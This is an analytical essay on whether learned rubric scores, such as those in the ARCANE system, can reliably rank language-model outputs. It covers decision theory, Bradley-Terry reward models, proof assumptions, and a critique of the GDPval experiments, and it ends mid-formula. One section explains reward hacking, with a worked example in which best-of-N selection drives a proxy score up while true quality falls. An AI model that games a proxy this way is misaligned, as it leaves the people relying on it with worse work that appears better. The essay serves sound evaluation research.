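# Learned rubrics as stand-ins for true utility: when a score can be trusted to rank outputs

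## Utility, rubrics and what it means to preserve an order

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work, each weighted by importance. Teachers have long used rubrics to grade essays, and AI developers now use them to score the output of language models. A program or a second model checks the output, such as a report, a piece of code or a medical answer, against each criterion, and the weighted total is its score. Developers use the score to choose among several outputs or to train the model that wrote them. In a learned rubric, a model also writes the criteria and weights, based on what a person has told it about their preferences. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) describes a system of this kind and claims that its score can rank outputs as the person would. Testing such a claim requires some terms from decision theory, the study of how preferences relate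 to choices.

### Preferences and utility

Suppose a client, a manager at a company considering a second warehouse, asks a language model for a report on the question. The model writes three versions, A, B and C. The client likes A best, then B, then C. That ranking is a preference order. The client is the stakeholder, meaning the person or body whose preferences the outputs should satisfy.

A utility function represents the order by giving each report a number, so that one report's number is higher than another's exactly when the client prefers the first. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 work for A, B and C, and so do 100, 7 and 0. The true utility of an output, written U*, is the number assigned by a utility function that represents the stakeholder's actual preferences. Nobody observes U* directly, so an experimenter has to infer it from choices, rankings and remarks.

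Some preferences have no such numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), preferences over a finite set of options have a utility function exactly when they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two reports, the client either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. These conditions suffice because each report can be scored by counting the reports it is at least as good as, including itself. If the client ranks three reports A, B and C from best to worst, A gets 3, B gets 2 and C gets 1. Completeness ensures that the count leaves out no comparison, and transitivity ensures that a better report always gets a higher count.

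The construction fails if preferences are not transitive. A client might prefer A to B for its costings, B to C for its clear advice, and C to A for its brevity. The numbers would then have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible.

Philosophers dispute both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many think rationality does not require a person to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Some also defend cycles like the one above, arguing that a different feature can stand out in each comparison. The classic reply is the money pump, an argument that someone with cyclic preferences would pay for each trade around the cycle and end up with their original report and less money. The problem is worse when the stakeholder is a committee, because majority preferences can be cyclic even when each member's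 are transitive. If three members rank the reports A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A committee that decides by majority vote may therefore have no U* for a score to match.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that utility functions also exist for a wide class of infinite sets of options, provided the preferences are continuous as well. When a utility function exists, infinitely many others represent the same preferences equally well, because any strictly increasing transformation, such as doubling every number or adding ten, preserves the order. A weakly increasing transformation, such as rounding, never reverses the order of two numbers, but it can make them equal and so erase a preference.

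### The rubric score

A proxy is a measurable score that someone uses in place of true utility. The proxy that Masters and colleagues use is a weighted sum. Their rubric for a task consists of M criteria with weights w₁ to w_M, each between 0 and 1, which add up to 1. Every criterion has a verifier, either a code check or a language model, which judges how far an output meets it on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of an output y is then

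û(y) = w₁v₁(y) + w₂v₂(y) + … + w_M v_M(y)

where v₁(y) is the verifier's judgment on the first criterion, and so on.

The client's rubric has four criteria. Code can count the pages, but the other three need a language model. The table gives invented judgments from two such models, one strict and one lenient, on the same three reports.

| Criterion | Weight | Strict: A | Strict: B | Strict: C | Lenient: A | Lenient: B | Lenient: C |
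|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The costs are correct | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The report recommends one option | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every figure has a source | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ten pages or fewer | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rubric score | | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

Suppose the client also marks the reports out of 1, giving A 0.90, B 0.85 and C 0.30. The strict verifier's scores are off by 0.45 on A, 0.45 on B and 0.10 on C. The lenient verifier's scores are never off by more than 0.05, and their mean squared error is about ninety times smaller. But the strict scores rank the reports in the client's order, while the lenient scores put B first. Report A has better costings but is too long, and in the lenient scores the 0.1 that B gets for brevity outweighs its weaker arithmetic.

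A proxy is order-preserving, or monotonic, if it ranks every pair of outputs in the same order as true utility does. On these three reports, the strict scores meet that definition, but the lenient scores do not, despite their accuracy.

The strict verifier's fault is also easier to repair. Doubling its scores gives 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, all within 0.10 of the client's marks, whereas no increasing transformation of the lenient scores will lift A above B. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) reports the same division in tests of 17 calibration methods, which adjust a language-model judge's scores after the fact. Fourteen of them reduced the judge's error by a statistically significant margin, and the paper attributes the gain to a corrected scale and distribution, with the ranking of items unchanged. The methods that apply a non-decreasing map cannot reorder items at all. The lenient verifier will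 match the client's order only if the rubric itself changes. Here a smaller weight on length would be enough, though there are preferences that no weighted sum can express.

### Three strengths of claim

A statement that a score "tracks" true utility can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

It can mean that the score orders every pair correctly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, write this condition as

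(û(y) − û(y′)) × (U*(y) − U*(y′)) > 0

for any two distinct outputs y and y′. The product is positive only when both differences have the same sign, so the better output always has the higher score. The condition implies that some strictly increasing function turns U* into û. A score with this property is an oracle for ranking, a scorer whose order anyone can take as correct without further checking. One misplaced pair refutes the claim, and the lenient verifier supplies one.

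A weaker claim is that outputs with higher scores are better on average. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by ranking the possible outputs for a task by score and requiring that the average true utility at each position never fall from the bottom of the ranking to the top. This can hold even if many individual pairs are in the wrong order. Because the claim is about averages, it needs a true utility in which the sizes of the differences mean something, and a preference order alone does not provide that.

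The remaining claim is that the score orders most pairs correctly. This is usually measured by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the proxy orders the same way as the reference judgment. The lenient verifier correctly ranks A and B over C but wrongly ranks B over A, so its pairwise accuracy is two out of three. Sun and colleagues fall back on this kind of claim when they turn from the ideal case to actual data. True utility can't be observed, and they assume that human annotators make more mistakes the closer two outputs are in quality. A developer can maximise only the probability that the score agrees with the annotators.

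A score that orders every pair correctly satisfies both weaker claims, but neither of those claims guarantees the other. For example, a proxy that puts the worst of ten outputs on top and orders the other nine perfectly still gets 36 of the 45 pairs right, an accuracy of 80 per cent. Gui and colleagues found a similar case in simulation, where the proxy had a rank accuracy of 0.828 but picking the top scorer from ever larger pools eventually gave worse results. The reverse can also happen. Suppose ten outputs share a high score, nine of them poor and one superb, and ten others share a low score and are all decent. The high scorers can have the better average even though nine in ten comparisons between the groups come out wrong.

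Writers on the subject use "monotonic" loosely for all three claims. Strictly, a proxy is monotonic if it orders every pair of outputs correctly. Masters and colleagues define their proxy this way, but they also call an improvement "monotonic" when average quality rises with the number of outputs sampled, which is a separate property. Readers therefore have to check which claim the evidence supports.

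### What people do with the score

The simplest use of a score is to rank a fixed candidate pool, the set of outputs generated for one task. If the client wants all three reports in order, the score must order every pair correctly. A client who wants to circulate any report that scores above 0.6 needs the absolute scores to be accurate, since the strict verifier would block all three reports despite ranking them perfectly. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) make this distinction between ranking and absolute levels in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, for comparisons of whole AI systems. They add that a ranking of systems can be reversed if the judge favours one system's style, such as long and elaborate answers.

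Best-of-N selection means generating N outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. As Gui and colleagues show, it depends only on the order of the scores, so the strict verifier's low numbers don't affect the choice. Ranking errors below the top output don't affect it either. With the lenient verifier, best-of-3 returns B, the client's second choice. Suppose another verifier ranked the reports A, C, B. Its pairwise accuracy would also be two out of three, and its one mistake would be much larger by the client's marks (0.55 against 0.05), but best-of-3 would return A, the client's first choice.

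Before rubrics became popular, the usual scorer in both tasks was a reward model, a neural network trained on preference judgments to give outputs a score. Annotators see two outputs and pick one. Developers then fit the network so that its scores predict the picks, most often with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

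where r is the network's score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the result as a proxy reward inferred from a model of human choices, and keeps it apart from the true reward, which the AI system never learns. Sun and colleagues argue that accurate probabilities are more than the job requires, since a reward model that gets the order right is enough to identify the good outputs. Rubrics and reward models are both proxies. A rubric has the advantage that the client can read it and object to a criterion.

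Training on the score requires more of the proxy. The sizes of the differences between scores now matter, as well as the order of the scores. And as the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, the model starts to produce outputs unlike those on which anyone checked the proxy. A result from Landesberg and Narayan gives some idea of this problem, although they compared existing systems and trained none. They fitted a judge's scores to reference labels on the outputs of one system. The fit carried over well to three others, but for a system deliberately set up to be unhelpful, the fitted scores were too high by 0.31 on average.

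Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, means pushing a proxy score up while true utility stalls or falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exactly computed example with five possible outputs. The proxy gives high scores to two low-quality outputs that are initially rare. A single random draw has an expected true reward of 0.3085. As best-of-N selection draws on more candidates, the proxy score keeps rising, but the true reward rises to about 0.680 and then falls towards 0.100. The true reward rises at first because selecting by the proxy mostly removes other weak outputs. It falls once the rare outputs appear in nearly every pool, because selection then settles on one of them.

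Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Goodhart had monetary policy in mind. The law is a warning about tendencies, and it does not apply to a proxy that orders every possible output correctly, because the output with the highest score is then the one the stakeholder likes best.

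## ARCANE: the claim that a learned rubric ranks like the stakeholder, and its proof

In ARCANE, one language model, the manager, talks to the stakeholder and writes the rubric, and other models, the workers, carry out the task. Masters and colleagues wanted a stakeholder to be able to change the system's aims by editing the rubric, without retraining any model. In their experiments the manager is Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and the workers run on GPT-5 with tools for spreadsheets, documents and code.

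In the warehouse example, the manager reads the client's request and drafts a rubric. The client comments on the draft, perhaps saying that correct costs matter more than brevity, and the manager revises it. They continue until the client is satisfied or the conversation reaches its maximum length. The manager then includes the rubric in the workers' instructions, the workers write N reports, and the manager returns the one with the highest rubric score. The client can also change the criteria and weights directly.

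### How the manager learns to write rubrics

Training changes only the manager. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the manager learns to imitate examples. Each example contains a task, a synthetic conversation with a stakeholder and a gold rubric, which an expert wrote and the experiment treats as the truth. The manager predicts the conversation and the rubric one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is the sum of −log p over all these tokens, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. By the end, it writes rubrics that resemble the experts'.

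In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the manager writes K different rubrics for each task, and a worker produces one output under each. The return for rubric k is U*(yₖ), the stakeholder's utility for the output yₖ, with the gold rubric's score standing in for that utility. Suppose four rubrics lead to reports with returns of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.11. Each rubric's advantage is its return minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training makes rubrics with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

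The algorithm for these updates is GSPO, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. In ARCANE it maximises the average over tasks of

(1/K) Σₖ min( sₖÂₖ , clip(sₖ, 1 − c, 1 + c) Âₖ ) − β·KL − C_clarify − C_compute

where Âₖ is the advantage of rubric k. The ratio sₖ compares the rubric's probability under the manager's new parameters with its probability under the old ones:

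sₖ = ( π_new(Rₖ) / π_old(Rₖ) )^(1/|Rₖ|)

|Rₖ| is the number of tokens in the rubric, so sₖ is an average change per token. If an update makes each of 200 tokens one per cent more likely, the whole rubric becomes about 7.3 times as likely, but sₖ is only 1.01. According to Qwen, the Alibaba team that developed GSPO, this averaging reduces variance and puts texts of different lengths on the same numerical scale. Clipping removes any gain from pushing sₖ beyond the range 1 ± c, which keeps each update small. The KL term penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the manager's distribution over rubrics has moved from its distribution after supervised training.

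The last two terms are costs. The clarification cost is

C_clarify = log(1 + 0.1·easy + 0.5·medium + hard) / log 16

where the variables count the manager's questions to the stakeholder by difficulty. A language model plays the stakeholder during training and rates the questions. One hard question costs 0.25, as do ten easy ones, and fifteen hard questions cost 1. The compute cost has the same logarithmic shape and covers the money and time that the verifiers use.

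In the pseudocode, the algorithm subtracts both costs from each return before it computes the advantages. As written, the clarification cost has no effect. All K rubrics follow the same conversation, so this cost lowers every return by the same amount and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean.

### The claim

Masters and colleagues call the resulting score a "monotonic proxy" for the stakeholder's true utility and infer that the rubric "can serve as an oracle for ranking candidate outputs". Read literally, this claim covers every pair of outputs.

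The passage uses R* for the rubric that the manager writes, while the experiments use it for the gold rubric. The claim is true by definition for the gold rubric, because the experiments treat its score as true utility, but it needs an argument for the manager's own rubric.

ARCANE suggests using the score in three ways: for best-of-N selection, for resampling outputs in proportion to their scores, and for guiding a search over unfinished outputs. A correct ranking is enough only for best-of-N. If reports A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1, resampling returns A half the time. If they score 100, 7 and 0, the ranking is the same, but resampling returns A 93 per cent of the time. Guiding a search needs a separate justification, because ranking finished reports correctly doesn't imply ranking unfinished drafts correctly.

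### The theorem

The paper supports this claim with a theorem in Appendix A about a scorer g, a function with adjustable parameters that gives each output a number. A developer fits g to the stakeholder's feedback, which can take several forms.

| Feedback | What the scorer must predict | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A rating of one output | The average rating | Squared error |
| A choice between two outputs | The probability of each choice | Log loss |
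| A pick from a list | The probability of each pick | Log loss |

A fixed function called the link converts scores into predictions. For ratings, the prediction is the score itself. For choices between two outputs, the link is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between their scores.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- **Coverage.** The outputs used in training come from the same sampler as the outputs that the scorer will later rank.
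- **Realizability.** Some setting of the scorer's parameters makes its predictions exactly right on the outputs that this sampler can produce.
- **A strictly proper loss.** For every item, the expected loss is lowest at one prediction only, and that prediction is the true value.

The last condition is that the loss must be lowest, on average, when the scorer predicts the true value. For example, if the client would pick A over B 62 per cent of the time, the scorer must do best on average by predicting exactly 62 per cent. Log loss meets this condition for probabilities, and squared error meets it for averages.

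Under these assumptions, any scorer that minimises the expected loss predicts the feedback exactly on the outputs the sampler can produce, except perhaps on a set with probability zero. If the link also rises strictly with the difference in score, and the expected feedback rises strictly with the difference in utility, the scorer ranks those outputs in the same order as U*.

The proof starts from the loss being strictly proper, which means that a wrong prediction on any item of feedback has a higher expected loss than the true value. The difference, or excess loss, is never negative, so its average over all items can be zero only if it is zero on practically every item. Realizability guarantees that some parameter setting brings this average to zero. A scorer that minimises the expected loss must do at least as well, so its average excess loss is also zero and its predictions are right on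 practically every item.

In the pairwise case, the stakeholder is assumed to pick A over B with probability

P(A over B) = σ( b(U*(A) − U*(B)) )

where b is a positive constant that is larger for more reliable stakeholders. Treat the client's marks for A and B, 0.90 and 0.85, as true utilities and let b be 10. The probability is then σ(0.5), or about 0.62. If the scorer predicts q, its expected loss is

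−0.62 log q − 0.38 log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.62/q = 0.38/(1 − q), whose only solution is q = 0.62. The scorer's prediction is σ(g(A) − g(B)), so it must score A 0.5 higher than B. Likewise, for every pair, the difference in score is b times the difference in utility, and the two always have the same sign.

The proof works only if the stakeholder sometimes chooses the worse output. If the stakeholder always chose the better output, the true probability of that choice would be 1, and no finite difference in score gives a predicted probability of exactly 1.

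### When the fit is only approximate

The theorem applies to a scorer that minimises its expected loss, and real training stops short of that minimum. In the example, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.663. A scorer that puts B slightly ahead, giving A a 48 per cent chance, has an expected loss of 0.704. If it makes that mistake on one pair in a hundred and reaches the minimum on the rest, its average loss is only 0.0004 above the minimum. A scorer can therefore come very close to the minimum and still reverse pairs of similar quality. Sun and colleagues, who study neural networks fitted to pairwise choices, call it unrealistic to assume that training reaches the global minimum.

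Coverage is also fragile. Masters and colleagues note that the guarantee applies only to outputs from the original sampler, and that changing the number of candidates, the temperature (how random the sampling is) or the sampler itself can change behaviour. In theory, the guarantee extends to almost any output under plain sampling, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability. In practice, a training set contains few of the unlikely texts, and mistakes on them barely change the average loss.

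Sun and colleagues prove a result that allows for such errors. They call a scorer that preserves order "order consistent". They also assume less about label noise than the logistic formula above does. The probability that an annotator picks the better output must rise as the gap in utility widens, but it can follow any rising curve between one half and 1, including Bradley-Terry as a special case.

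Suppose that a scorer disagrees with the annotators on at most a share δε of pairs, where ε is below 0.15. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average. Here it implies that, for all but a share δ of pairs, the rate of disagreement at that pair's utility gap is below ε. Suppose also that, on all but a share κ of pairs, the annotators are right with a probability of at least √(1 − 3ε + ε²) + ε. Then the scorer agrees with true utility on at least

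1 − 4ε − κ − δ

of all pairs.

With ε and δ at 0.05 and κ at 0.10, the scorer must match the annotators on 99.75 per cent of pairs, and the annotators must be right at least 97.3 per cent of the time on 90 per cent of pairs. The formula then guarantees a correct order for only 65 per cent of pairs. This bound is loose. A scorer can misorder a pair only if it disagrees with the annotators or the annotators are wrong, and adding those two probabilities gives a guarantee of about 92 per cent in the same case.

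Either way, the guarantee depends on how accurate the labels are. In an example with two outputs from one model on one prompt and normally distributed utilities, Sun and colleagues calculate that annotators would label between 67.5 and 84.3 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on their reliability and how much quality varies. A scorer cannot predict random mistakes, so it could not match such annotators 99.75 per cent of the time. The bound would therefore not prove that the scorer ranks well, though it might, because random mistakes average out over many comparisons.

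They also show that, under some conditions on how utility is distributed, annotators label more accurately when they compare outputs for different prompts, since the gaps in quality tend to be wider. These labels could improve a scorer, but a candidate pool still consists of outputs for a single task, where the gaps are narrow.

### What ARCANE trains instead

Everything proved so far concerns a scorer fitted to the stakeholder's feedback. Neither stage of ARCANE's training fits one.

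The supervised stage comes closer to meeting the theorem's requirements because log loss is strictly proper. But this stage trains the manager to predict the text of a gold rubric, while the theorem requires predictions of what the stakeholder thinks of outputs. A manager that reproduced the gold rubric perfectly would rank outputs as that rubric does, given the same verifiers. An imperfect copy might rank them differently, because a wrong weight might be a single-token error that could add no more to the loss than a harmless change of wording.

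In the reinforcement stage, the return depends on the output that a worker produced under the rubric, but the objective doesn't include the rubric's own score for that output. Each rubric also gets only one output, so training never tests whether a rubric can distinguish between two outputs. Best-of-N selection depends on this ability, because one rubric has to rank N outputs written under it.

The lenient verifier's judgments from the warehouse example show how far these tasks can diverge. With the client's original weights, the judgments wrongly put B ahead of A. If most of the weight on length is moved to costs, so that costs have 0.48 and length has 0.02, report A scores 0.94 and B scores 0.88, which is the right order. But because the criteria are the same, a worker that tries to meet all four would write much the same report under either set of weights. The two rubrics would then earn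 about the same return, so training would do little to favor the one that ranks correctly.

In ARCANE, the theorem calibrates the evaluator, while GSPO trains the manager on the utility of outputs minus costs. ARCANE claims only that the manager's expected return should not fall, apart from a small error term. This claim is about how good the outputs are. It does not imply that the rubric ranks them correctly, and the paper does not show that a well-trained manager produces an order-preserving score.

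Reinforcement may still improve ranking somewhat, because a criterion that shows a worker what the client values can also help a verifier recognise it, and the KL term keeps the manager's rubrics close to the expert style it learned first. In the experiment, rankings did move closer to the gold rubric's after reinforcement, though some outputs were still out of place. This supports the weaker claim that the score orders many pairs correctly, but the theorem provides no further evidence for it.

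### One rubric, two uses

ARCANE uses each rubric twice. The workers read it before they write, and the verifiers then apply it to their outputs. So the rubric shapes the pool of candidates that it is later used to rank.

This weakens the coverage assumption. If the client edits the rubric, the workers receive new instructions and produce a different range of outputs. Steering the workers this way is one of the system's main attractions, but every edit changes the sampler that the guarantee depends on.

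Good instructions can also make ranking harder. Suppose eight workers all follow the client's rubric closely, so every report is under ten pages, recommends one option and gives sources for its figures. Their scores will all be close to 1, and small inconsistencies in the verifier may decide which report wins. The differences that matter to the client may be in something the rubric omits, such as whether the site floods. The workers weren't told to look into flooding, and a report that covers it anyway gets no credit for doing so. But if clear instructions have made all eight reports good, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

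A recent experiment suggests that a rubric can be much better at one of these jobs than at the other. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had three models write rubrics for 105 questions from HealthBench, a set of health questions with expert-written rubrics. Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, answered each question and then edited its answer as little as possible so that it passed every criterion in a generated rubric. If the generated rubric was a good instruction, the edited answer should also have met more of the expert's criteria than the original answer did.

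Editing answers to pass the generated criteria rarely made them pass expert criteria that they had previously failed. With rubrics from Opus-5, the edited answers gained a net 11 per cent of those expert criteria. With rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was not significantly above zero. Yet the scores from all three sets of rubrics had correlated moderately with the expert scores. When the model instead edited its answers to fail every generated criterion, they lost 55 to 70 per cent of the expert criteria that they had previously passed.

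Skalnes and colleagues also edited the answers one criterion at a time. When the model corrected only an answer's failure on one generated criterion, the answer did not improve on any expert criterion in 82 to 87 per cent of cases. The best rubric writer also depended on what the rubrics were used for. Only Opus-5's rubrics led to significantly better answers, while DeepSeek's were the best at detecting answers that the model had deliberately made worse by the expert's standards.

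These rubrics came from models that saw only the question. ARCANE's manager also has a conversation with the stakeholder and special training, so its rubrics may well make better instructions. The HealthBench rubrics were passable as scorers but mostly poor as instructions. ARCANE reasons in the other direction, training its rubrics as instructions and claiming that they are therefore good scorers. The experiment did not test that claim, but it does show that a rubric's success in one use is weak evidence of success in the other.

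Masters and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. The manager could learn criteria that correlate with utility without causing it, and the training objective does not specifically penalise such criteria. They propose adding penalties based on causal reasoning, or on whether a criterion holds across different settings.

Suppose that good warehouse reports usually have an appendix, because careful authors tend to add one. A criterion that asks for an appendix would then help to rank reports by authors who had never seen the rubric. Workers who have read the rubric will mostly add an appendix whether or not they have anything to put in it. Reinforcement gives the manager little reason to drop the criterion, since a needless appendix hardly lowers the report's utility and takes the verifier little time to check. But the criterion still counts when the verifiers score the reports, so an excellent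 report without an appendix can score below a mediocre one that has it. The client can delete the criterion, but only if they read the rubric and realise that they never cared about appendices.

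## ARCANE: what the experiment measured

Masters and colleagues tested ARCANE on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of office work from 44 occupations. Professionals based the tasks on their own jobs, and each takes an expert about seven hours on average. The outputs are files such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Masters and colleagues used 219 of these, excluding file types they could not handle, such as audio. They trained the manager on 175 tasks and set aside 44 for testing.

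Expert annotators wrote a gold rubric of 9 to 12 criteria for each task. Some criteria cover the output's basic form, such as whether the right file exists, others cover facts and calculations, and the rest cover qualities such as clarity and style. In the rubric for a healthcare financial report, 20 of the 100 points are for revenue totals that match the source, which code can check. Another 10 are for a professional tone, which a language model has to judge. Across all the gold rubrics, code checks 670 criteria and a language model judges 1,931, or 74 per cent.

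Alongside the Qwen3-8B manager and the GPT-5 workers, the experiment used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, as the verifier.

### A rubric in place of the stakeholder

The "true utility" in the results is the score from the gold rubric, which is itself a weighted checklist with a language model judging most of the items. No client ranked the outputs, so the experiment can show how closely a learned rubric's ranking matches a gold rubric's, but not whether a client would agree with either.

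GDPval's own grading uses expert rankings instead. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave experts in the relevant occupation a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled outputs to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts often considered style, format and appearance as well as correctness. They agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 66 per cent of the time, and the researchers do not consider it a full substitute for experts. The developers of EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, now point users to public rubrics for GDPval, but warn that scores from a user's own language-model judge are not official GDPval results.

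Masters and colleagues checked whether their annotators were consistent. On 20 tasks that two people annotated, Cohen's kappa for the choice of criteria was 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The weights differed by 3.2 points on average. The annotators evidently had similar ideas about what to check, but that doesn't mean experts would prefer the outputs with the highest scores.

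Expert rubrics and expert preferences can differ considerably. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks. Practising lawyers either scored the documents against an expert-written rubric or chose between them in pairs. The lawyers' choices favoured the document of higher intended quality 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 54.2 per cent for their rubric scores and 50 per cent for guessing.

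Averaging the judgments on each task widened the gap. The Spearman correlation with the intended order, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation, was 0.908 for the pairwise choices and 0.150 for the rubric scores. Some of the lawyers' success with pairwise choices may come from a preference for long documents, because the better documents also tended to be longer. After 300 further comparisons with the lengths reversed, Yang and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of the preference for the better document was associated with length. Lawyers who applied a rubric written by legal experts could barely recover the intended order, but this result depends on the particular rubrics used, and better ones might have done more.

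A gold rubric can also be wrong. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports confirmed errors in expert rubrics for financial research. Three analysts compared expert and machine-written rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which, and each significantly preferred the machine-written ones. A learned rubric that disagrees with the gold rubric may therefore be the better one, but ARCANE's experiment would count the disagreement as an error.

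### The verifier and the workers

Language models tend to overrate their own outputs and those of related models. Masters and colleagues say they guarded against this by choosing verifiers from different model families than the workers. But the models they name for the main experiment, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, are both OpenAI GPT models, as is GPT-4o, which an appendix lists as the judge for the gold rubrics.

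*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that code can check to measure this bias. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. Its verdicts were 97 per cent accurate overall, so these mistakes were rare. On a test of simple instructions, GPT-5's bias was not statistically significant. The paper also found similar patterns within model families, though GPT-4.1 was not among its judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) likewise found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own families.

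This bias matters less for ranking than for average utilities. GPT-5 wrote all eight candidates in a pool, so a verifier that is equally generous to all of them would inflate the average utilities but leave the candidates' order unchanged. Masters and colleagues report similar qualitative results from a few runs with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku as the worker, where the worker and verifier came from different model families.

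A more serious problem is that the same verifier, GPT-4.1, applied both rubrics. Suppose GPT-4.1 scores confident prose too highly. A confidently written warehouse report will then score well on both the gold rubric's "professional tone" and the learned rubric's "persuasive recommendation". The two rankings will agree more closely, even if the client doesn't care for confident prose. To remove this effect, people or an unrelated model would have to apply the gold rubric.

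### The utility of the chosen outputs

Masters and colleagues compared four versions of the system. In the version without a rubric, the workers saw only the task, and the manager chose an output by its own judgment. In two others, the manager wrote a rubric, after supervised training alone in one and after supervised training followed by GSPO in the other. In the last, the workers and the manager had the gold rubric.

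The table gives the average gold-rubric score on the 44 test tasks. At N = 8 the manager picks one of eight outputs, while at N = 1 there is only one.

| Version | N = 1 | N = 8 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Supervised rubric | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| GSPO rubric | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Gold rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

The N = 1 column shows how well each rubric works as an instruction. The GSPO rubric improved the average output by 0.04 over no rubric, a third of the gold rubric's improvement. The rest of the GSPO rubric's advantage at N = 8 came from having eight outputs instead of one.

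This gain is evidence that the learned rubrics can rank outputs. Picking at random from a pool gives the pool's average utility on average, however large the pool is. The average utility of the chosen output rose from 0.62 to 0.74, so the manager must have picked better than at random. The supervised rubric also led to better-than-random picks, though the gain was smaller. The manager without a rubric gained nothing, so its choices were apparently no better than random.

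That comparison also changes the judge. The manager, a small model, chose the output itself when it had no rubric, whereas GPT-4.1 judged the outputs when there was a learned rubric. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger judge, and the experiment has no version in which GPT-4.1 picks the best output without a rubric. Such a test is easy to set up. For example, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 choose among four GDPval outputs after seeing only the request and the files. It is also unclear which model was the worker in the no-rubric version, because most of the ARCANE paper gives it as GPT-5 but the discussion of limitations calls it Qwen-3.

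The table also omits the utility of the best output in each pool. Suppose the GSPO pools had an average utility of 0.62. If their best outputs averaged 0.74, the rubric would have found the best output every time. If their best outputs averaged 0.90, the rubric would have captured only 0.12 of a possible 0.28, or 43 per cent. The gold rubric's 0.81 can't supply the missing figure, because it comes from a different pool, written by workers who had read the gold rubric. In that pool the gold rubric picks the best output by definition, so its gain of 0.11 is the largest possible.

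Masters and colleagues note that utility rises with N at about the same rate for the learned and gold rubrics. They infer that the learned rubrics approximate the gold rubric's scoring function. But a rubric that ranks outputs poorly can match the gold rubric's gain if the outputs in its pool vary more in quality, because there is more to gain from choosing among them.

An appendix defines the main measure as the highest true utility among a task's outputs, regardless of which output the rubric would choose. If the N = 8 column reports this maximum, it contains no evidence about ranking, and similar gains for all three rubrics would be unsurprising. But the result without a rubric is flat, which would be unlikely under that definition because the best of eight outputs should almost always beat a single one. The main text also describes choosing outputs by their rubric scores. The figures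 therefore probably do measure selection, but the paper should have been clear about this.

The comparison between the two learned rubrics has a smaller discrepancy. At N = 8, Masters and colleagues report average utilities of 0.6817 for the supervised rubric and 0.7460 for GSPO, a difference of 0.064, but they give the average improvement per task as 0.044. These two numbers should be equal on the same 44 tasks. Leaving out tied tasks would make the average improvement larger, so it would not explain the lower figure.

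GSPO did better on 22 tasks and worse on 19. Tossing a coin for each of those 41 tasks would produce at least 22 wins about 38 per cent of the time. The reported significance, p = 0.018, comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the sizes of the differences. GSPO's wins were mostly larger than its losses. All the runs used one random seed, so the test can't show how much the result would vary if the manager were trained again.

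### How closely the rankings agreed

The other main measure compares whole rankings. For each task, Masters and colleagues scored eight outputs with both the learned rubric and the gold rubric, then calculated the normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG@8). *RankSHAP* (2024) describes NDCG as an extremely popular measure, often used for search engines and online shops, where the best items should be near the top of the list.

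The learned rubric puts the outputs in order. Each output's true utility is then divided by a number that grows with its position, and the results are added up:

DCG = u₁/log₂ 2 + u₂/log₂ 3 + … + u₈/log₂ 9

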